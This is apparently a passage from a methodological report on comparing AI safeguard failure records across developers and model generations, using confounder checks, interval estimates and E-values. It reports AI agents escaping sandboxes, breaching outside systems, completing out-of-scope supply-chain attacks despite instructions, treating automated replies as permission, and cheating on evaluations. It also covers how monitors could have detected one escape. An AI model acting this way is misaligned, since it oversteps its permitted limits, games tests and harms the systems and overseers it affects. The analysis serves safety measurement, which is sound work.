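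A replay gives this view some further support. According to Business Today, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built this monitoring within weeks, so it apparently had the means to detect the escape. But the developers already knew what had happened when they built it.

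The July escape is probably best recorded as within the design, with a note that OpenAI might reasonably disagree. OpenAI has since moved away from depending on one barrier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines sandboxing with alignment training, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

### Why the public cases can't settle the question

Most of the placings depend on design bases that developers described after the event. In August 2026, a month after the breach, OpenAI listed the risks its network controls were intended to address. The list includes unauthorised outgoing traffic, so by its wording the escape was within the design. But OpenAI also says that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, so it could argue that the attack was more severe than it had planned for. The list does not specify how severe an attack the controls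 were meant to withstand, so it does not settle which reading is right.

Two rows in the table have a firmer basis. OpenAI announced its 30-minute limit for human responders before the September incident, and Anthropic's policy distinguishes known from novel weapons. The weapons filter's misses fall outside its design, which supports the idea that failures concentrate where the hazard exceeds the design, but the shutdown counts against it because it falls within its design.

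Inferring severity from the outcome also makes the argument circular. If agents escape from a sandbox, an observer may conclude that they were stronger than its designers expected, and then count the escape as evidence that sandboxes fail against unexpectedly strong agents. In New Orleans, the water level did not depend on whether a wall broke, so engineers could record 2.2 metres at 17th Street and conclude that the wall had failed below its design level. An AI record needs a measure of severity that somebody can take before the outcome is known.

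The amount of reasoning a model is allowed to do before it answers could be one such measure. OpenAI gave agents in the July test a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than customers can use. The chance that an agent joined the message board rose with its budget and could rise with the difficulty of its task. This is the closest public data to a fragility curve for limits on agents, but it mainly shows how often agents put pressure on the limits. A fragility curve would also need to show how often the limits held.

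The severity of a demand can also change during a single run. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as the agent gains access to more tools, so he recommends a new assessment after each change. The form should have room for the conditions both at the start and at the moment of escape, because the same failure might fall within the design when judged by the first and beyond it when judged by the second.

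Mild demands are the most likely to go unrecorded. In the earlier example, 15 failures happened at the design level and four at twice that level. Suppose all four severe failures become public, but only one in ten of the others does, because most cause no visible harm. The record would then contain four severe failures and one or two ordinary ones, so the hazard would exceed the design in about 72 percent of published failures, although the true share is 21 percent.

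OpenAI's new disclosure process could reduce this bias. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident needn't cause harm or belong to a wider pattern to qualify for disclosure. But OpenAI says its first six reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Cases where a safeguard holds against a severe attack may also go unrecorded, which would make the failure rate for hazards beyond the design look higher than it is.

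### What data would settle it

To test the claim for one safeguard, a developer would need to publish a dated design basis before the recording period begins, then record every demand it can find, including those where the safeguard worked. Somebody who has not seen the outcome would need to rate the severity of each demand, and each record would need to state whether the safeguard was present, switched on and correctly configured. The developer would also have to audit a sample of apparently uneventful use, or the record would again miss the mildest failures.

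A large difference in failure rates can show up in relatively few cases. With 15 failures in 95 demands at the design level, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the failure rate is about 10 to 24 percent. With four failures in five demands at twice that level, it is about 38 to 96 percent. The intervals don't overlap, so these 100 demands, if independent, would be enough to show that the rate is higher beyond the design. But if the true rate at twice the design level were only 30 percent, five demands would probably produce one or two failures, too few to distinguish it from the rate at the design level.

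Severe demands are rare, so developers could add tests at several levels of severity and check the results against real demands, as nuclear engineers do with diesel generators. For a weapons filter, the levels could be hours of expert effort. For a sandbox, they could be reasoning budgets, and developers would count the runs at each level in which an agent tried to escape and the runs in which it succeeded. These tests would give the failure rate at each level. To find the share of failures beyond the design, developers would have to combine those rates with a count of how often each level occurs in real use, because testers choose how many severe attacks to run.

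If the failure rate rose steeply with severity, that would be a reason to strengthen the safeguard or keep the most capable models away from it. If the rate hardly changed, that would suggest a fault like the gap behind the New Orleans walls, or a safeguard that is often switched off. OpenAI already has the participation rates by reasoning budget from its July test. The most useful addition would be the number of escape attempts its limits stopped at each budget.

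## How to compare developers and model generations

Two developers, or two generations of one model, can have different failure rates for reasons unrelated to their safeguards. One model may have faced harder demands, or its developer may have searched more thoroughly for its failures or published more of them. Anyone comparing two records has to check for these confounders before crediting or blaming a safeguard.

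### Severity of demands

In this invented example, two developers each record 1,000 demands.

| | Mild demands that failed | Severe demands that failed | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2 of 200 (1%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |
| Developer B | 16 of 800 (2%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |

Developer A's overall failure rate is about two and a half times developer B's, yet A fails less often on both mild and severe demands. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because four-fifths of A's demands were severe, compared with one-fifth of B's. The developers can be compared fairly by calculating how each would have done with the same mix. If half the demands were severe, A would fail on 10.5 percent and B on 13.5 percent. With A's actual mix, B would fail on 20.4 percent.

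The corrected gap is also much less certain. The 9.6-point gap between the overall rates is too large to be due to chance, but a reader who relied on it would be confident in the wrong answer. On the equal mix, the gap is 3 points in A's favour, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 points in B's favour to 6.4 points in A's, so A's lead is not conclusive.

To detect this problem, whoever compiles the record needs each request's severity rated by somebody who doesn't know the outcome. Without those ratings, a large difference in customers is a warning sign. A developer that sells mainly to security companies will probably see more hacking requests than one that sells to schools.

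An incident's disclosure route can mislead comparisons, just as its severity can. Kumar and colleagues took the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted and sorted them by how independently the system worked. The share with real harm rises steeply with autonomy, but so does the share from observed attacks and safety failures, which nearly always involve real harm.

| Autonomy | Records | Real harm | Observed attacks and safety failures | Real harm, adjusted (same 336 records) | Real harm, adjusted (all 487 records) |
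|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 22% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 32% | 45% |

The last column shows a separate check in which Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes. With that adjustment, the steep rise disappears. But they ran this check on the full catalogue, which also includes cases where the AI was the target, cases where a person acted on its output, and 44 records of physical systems without generative AI, 43 of which involved real harm. The difference between 8 percent and 42 percent therefore reflects both the adjustment and the change in which cases were counted.

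The preceding column avoids this by applying the same method to the published counts for the 336 records. The gap between the highest and lowest shares then shrinks from 46 points to 10. Autonomy may still matter, but these records can't establish that it does, partly because the approval group contains only one observed attack and one safety failure. None of the figures is a failure rate, because the registry has no denominator.

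### Use, detection and disclosure

The amount of use is the easiest confounder to spot. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, public incidents involving generative AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while businesses' spending on access to models grew 25-fold. By its estimate, incidents per dollar in 2025 were 8.7 percent of their 2023 level. Anyone compiling the record can divide each developer's incident count by each of two or three measures of use and see whether the developers' ranking changes. If it does, the comparison depends on which measure is used.

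Two models' exposure can also be too similar to explain much of the difference in their incident counts. In AISI's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one, though Mythos 5 had only eight more runs in total.

Detection effort is harder to see from outside. Suppose developers A and B each report 45 incidents. An auditor plants 100 known cases in each company's logs, and A's monitors find 90 while B's find 30. If real incidents are as easy to find as the planted ones, A had about 50 incidents and B about 150. Where nobody can plant cases, recording who first noticed each failure helps. A developer that learns of most of its failures from victims and journalists probably has many more that it doesn't know about.

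A policy change can look like a change in detection or behaviour. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable, and took down the existing links in bulk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* leaves these takedowns out of its count of moderation measures OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, because they would have made up over 80 percent of the total. Including them would have made 2025 look like a dramatic improvement.

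Even when two companies know equally much about their failures, the record is distorted if one is more willing to disclose them. Outside researchers also distort it by choosing which products to study. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 registry records described above, none of them with real harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed those records, the share with real harm rose from 24 to 31 percent. Someone compiling the record can repeat a comparison leaving out each of the largest sources in turn, and can also run it separately for each disclosure route. If the order of two developers depends on a single website, the difference may reflect which products its researchers chose to study.

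### Changes to models, safeguards and attackers

Developers rarely change one thing at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high risk, and reports that it also changed other parts of training, including the composition of the data and the grading. OpenAI requires safeguards for models at the Critical level to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. If Astra fails less often in service than Sol, the model, the refusals or the surrounding safeguards could be responsible.

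Testing all four combinations of old and new can separate the effects. With invented failure rates, the results might look like this:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 5% |
| New model | 6% | 4% |

The whole upgrade cuts failures by 6 points. Added to the old product alone, the new model cuts them by 4 points, but it cuts them by only 1 once the new safeguards are in place, because the model and the safeguards stop some of the same failures. A developer that credits the new model with 4 points and the new safeguards with 5 counts some of the improvement twice.

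When a safeguard reaches customers at different times, a compiler can get some evidence of its effect from real use. The compiler measures how failures changed among customers who got it early, then subtracts the change over the same weeks among those still waiting. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes this kind of comparison for laws on human oversight that take effect earlier in some jurisdictions than in others. The comparison works only if failures would have changed by about the same amount in both groups without the safeguard. A developer that sends a new filter first to its most attacked customers would break that condition.

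Attackers adapt, so a safeguard may look best just after release. Comparing a generation's first month with its predecessor's full year would favour the newer one. It is fairer to compare both at the same age and to count old and new attacks separately. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Blocking the old jailbreaks shows that OpenAI has fixed known weaknesses. If those jailbreaks stay blocked while new attacks succeed more often, attackers have probably found something new.

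A clean record in a new safeguard's first two weeks is also weak evidence that it is strong, because people may not yet have spent enough time trying to break it. Even AISI's experts needed hours to break the safeguards on later models.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Tests run with safeguards off, such as AISI's July runs, measure the model rather than the product. If a compiler records their results as product failures, developers that allow such tests will look worse than those that refuse. The configuration field on the case form should catch this mistake. Any figure obtained with a safeguard off belongs in a separate column, next to the figure from the same test with it on, if one exists.

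When that condition is met, giving successive models the same test removes several confounders. AISI did this in September 2026, in a simulation where agents could attack software outside the scope of their task. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that plants malicious code in software other people use) in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

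The percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If there were 48 runs each, the 95 percent intervals are about 18 to 43 percent for Astra and 2 to 17 percent for Sol, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, which is too close to Sol's rate to conclude that GPT-5.5 is safer.

This is good evidence that Astra was more inclined than Sol to go out of bounds in this situation when nothing stopped it. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. The result doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that are supposed to block this activity. If Astra's classifiers missed 5 percent of attacks and Sol's missed 30 percent (both figures invented), 1.5 percent of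 Astra's runs and 1.9 percent of Sol's would end in a completed attack, so the product with Astra would be slightly safer even though Astra is the more dangerous model.

Permission requests could also change the ranking. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In a product where a person answers such requests, that person could have refused Astra's, though the test can't show how often they would have.

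Other tests of the same two models point in different directions:

| Test, with safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond its permitted targets | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: took over a simulated company network, as instructed | None | 11 of 11 completed runs |

OpenAI based its test on lessons from the Hugging Face breach and gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. Its results, 48 percent for Sol and zero for Astra, are the opposite of AISI's. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may have learned to respect limits in one kind of situation and not in another. OpenAI may also have trained Astra against the kind of failure it then tested for, although the result doesn't establish that. Anyone who claims that Astra is "better behaved" than Sol needs to say in which situation.

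The third test measures ability, since the agents were supposed to attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI found no successes for Sol, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. A network barrier that held against Sol has therefore not been tested against an attacker as capable as either Astra model. The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, because GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 78 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 with one as low as 76 percent. Their median costs per success do differ, at $168 and $429.

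Comparisons across developers have an extra problem, because a test may suit one company's models better. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Even one neutral tester's results can rank the companies differently. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI caught Sol trying to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs on its hacking evaluations, against 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's July runs, Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than Sol. These results don't conflict, because the two Claude models differ, but which company looks worse depends on which result a reader sees.

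### Missing cases and hidden factors

Some confounders will remain after all these checks. Two calculations can show how much they would have to matter.

One gives bounds for missing outcomes, a method that Srivastava and Sah recommend for incident databases and credit to Charles Manski. If ρ is the share of demands with no known outcome and r is the failure rate among the rest, the true rate lies between these limits:

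lowest = (1 − ρ) × r

highest = (1 − ρ) × r + ρ

The lower limit assumes that the safeguard held in every missing case, and the upper limit that it failed in every one. In the two-developer example, A failed on 20 percent of severe demands and B on 25 percent. Suppose those rates describe only the demands with a known outcome:

| Share of outcomes missing | A's true rate | B's true rate |
|---|---|---|
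| 2% | 19.6–21.6% | 24.5–26.5% |
| 5% | 19.0–24.0% | 23.8–28.8% |
| 10% | 18.0–28.0% | 22.5–32.5% |

With 2 percent of outcomes missing, A stays ahead whatever happened in those cases, but with 5 percent missing, the ranges overlap. In general, if both developers lack the same share ρ of outcomes and their known rates differ by d, the missing cases could reverse the order unless ρ is below d ÷ (1 + d), which is 4.8 percent here. These bounds ignore chance, which would widen them. They are also pessimistic by design, and auditing a random sample of the missing cases can narrow them considerably. If nobody knows how many cases are missing, the compiler can at least publish the value of ρ above which the order could reverse.

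The other calculation is the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a difference completely. For a ratio RR between two failure rates, where RR is above 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, A's overall failure rate is 2.45 times B's (16.2 ÷ 6.6), so the E-value is 2.45 + √(2.45 × 1.45), or about 4.3. A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were 4.3 times as common among A's demands and made failure 4.3 times as likely. If either ratio were lower, the other would have to be higher.

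In this case the factor is known to be the severity of the demands. Severe demands were four times as common at A, slightly less than 4.3, but they were 12.5 to 20 times as likely to fail, which more than makes up for the shortfall. Someone with only the two overall rates could have calculated the 4.3 and asked whether the companies' customers might differ that much, which is easily possible for a hacking filter.

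AISI's September result has a ratio of about 4.6 and an E-value of about 8.7, so a hidden difference between two sets of runs on the same test would have to be large to explain the result. The E-value doesn't address AISI's own reservation about simulation awareness, which is about whether the models would behave the same way outside the simulation. The calculation also treats the ratio as exact, so a compiler with few cases should repeat it with the end of the interval closest to 1.

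### Keeping the record over time

A record that covers several model generations needs a dated log of everything that could change the numbers. For OpenAI, part of it might look like this:

| Date | Change | Comparison to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 30-minute limits for handling alerts | Judging earlier responses by these limits |
| September 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra, with stricter refusals for flagged users | Treating failures before and after as one product's record |
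| September 2026 | New process for disclosing incidents | Reading a rise in published cases as a rise in failures |
| After the escape of 20 September 2026 | Two independent blocks on the route the agent had used | Counting earlier escapes by that route against the new barrier |

The compiler also needs rules for deciding when old evidence still applies:

- If neither the safeguard nor the model has changed, the old evidence counts in full, provided that the attacks have stayed similar.
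- If only the model has changed, old failures still count until somebody repairs the cause. Old successes count only for demands of similar severity, since a sandbox that held a weaker model may not hold a stronger one.
- If the safeguard has changed, a new count begins. The developer should rerun the old failures on the new version, because a repair that leaves most of them in place is hardly a new safeguard.
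- If nobody knows what changed, the old evidence stays in the record as history but doesn't enter the current rate.

Restarting the count of demands after a small change wastes information. A compromise is to count each old demand as a fraction of a new one. Suppose a filter had no failures in 300 demands before a minor update and none in 60 since. By the rule of three, the new demands alone put its failure rate below 5 percent, and all 360 together would put it below about 0.8 percent. If each old demand counts as half, the total is 210 and the limit is about 1.4 percent. The choice of one half is a judgement, so the compiler should make it before looking at the new results and publish the other two limits as well.

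Evidence about agents goes out of date especially quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, and warns insurers that their loss data will lag behind. At that pace, the agents in a year-old record could complete tasks only about one-eighth as long as today's agents can.

A correction should show the old entry, the new one, the date, the reason and who asked for it. Kumar and colleagues give each record in their registry a permanent number that they never reuse. When two records turned out not to involve AI, they labelled them instead of deleting them, so a reader who cited either one can still find it. Developers will often have the best information about their own cases, but someone else should decide whether to make a correction, particularly if it would improve the developer's rate. The registry's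 planned correction process, which would be independent of the founders' employer, was not yet running when the edition closed.

That edition ends on 5 September 2026 and does not change, so others can reproduce its statistics. Frozen editions also show how late some cases become public. According to Help Net Security, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the prime minister confirmed it only in late September. An edition closed on 5 September would therefore omit the breach and make June look better than it was. Such delays make recent months, and therefore the newest models, look better than they should. To compare two generations, a compiler can count only the cases that became public within, for example, six months of each release.

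Tests also need version labels. AISI's simulated company network gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to correct this in the next version and test two starting positions. A later model that fails the new version may be no weaker than Astra, so AISI would have to rerun the older models on it to compare them. The testing company Irregular avoids this problem in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by comparing Astra and Sol on the same snapshot of its benchmark. Similarly, if the coding rules for case records change, the compiler should recode the old cases before drawing a trend.

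### When not to publish a ranking

Developers should never be ranked by number of published failures, because a developer could improve its rank by publishing less. Kumar and colleagues also rule out using their registry, which has no denominators, to rank vendors.

Even with denominators, a compiler should hold back a ranking in any of these situations:

- The order changes with a reasonable choice of denominator, or when one large source drops out.
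- The records don't show how severe the demands were.
- The bounds for missing outcomes overlap, or chance could easily explain the gap.
- One developer's cases come mostly from its own reports and the other's from the press.
- The figures come from tests with safeguards off, but readers would take them as a verdict on the product.

These conditions will rule out most rankings for now. Srivastava and Sah estimate that reliably detecting even a threefold difference in harm between high and low automation would take more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them with low automation. The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records for the whole industry.

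A ranking can also be wrong for some readers when the data are good. Suppose A failed on 30 percent of severe demands instead of 20, and the other rates stayed the same. A would then do better on mild demands (failing on 1 percent against B's 2) and B would do better on severe ones (25 percent against A's 30). If s is the share of a buyer's demands that are severe, A's overall failure rate is 1 + 29s percent and B's is 2 + 23s percent. The rates are equal when s is one-sixth, so a school with few severe demands should choose A, and a bank under constant attack should choose B. Buyers can work this out if the compiler publishes the rates at each level of severity, but not from a ranking alone.
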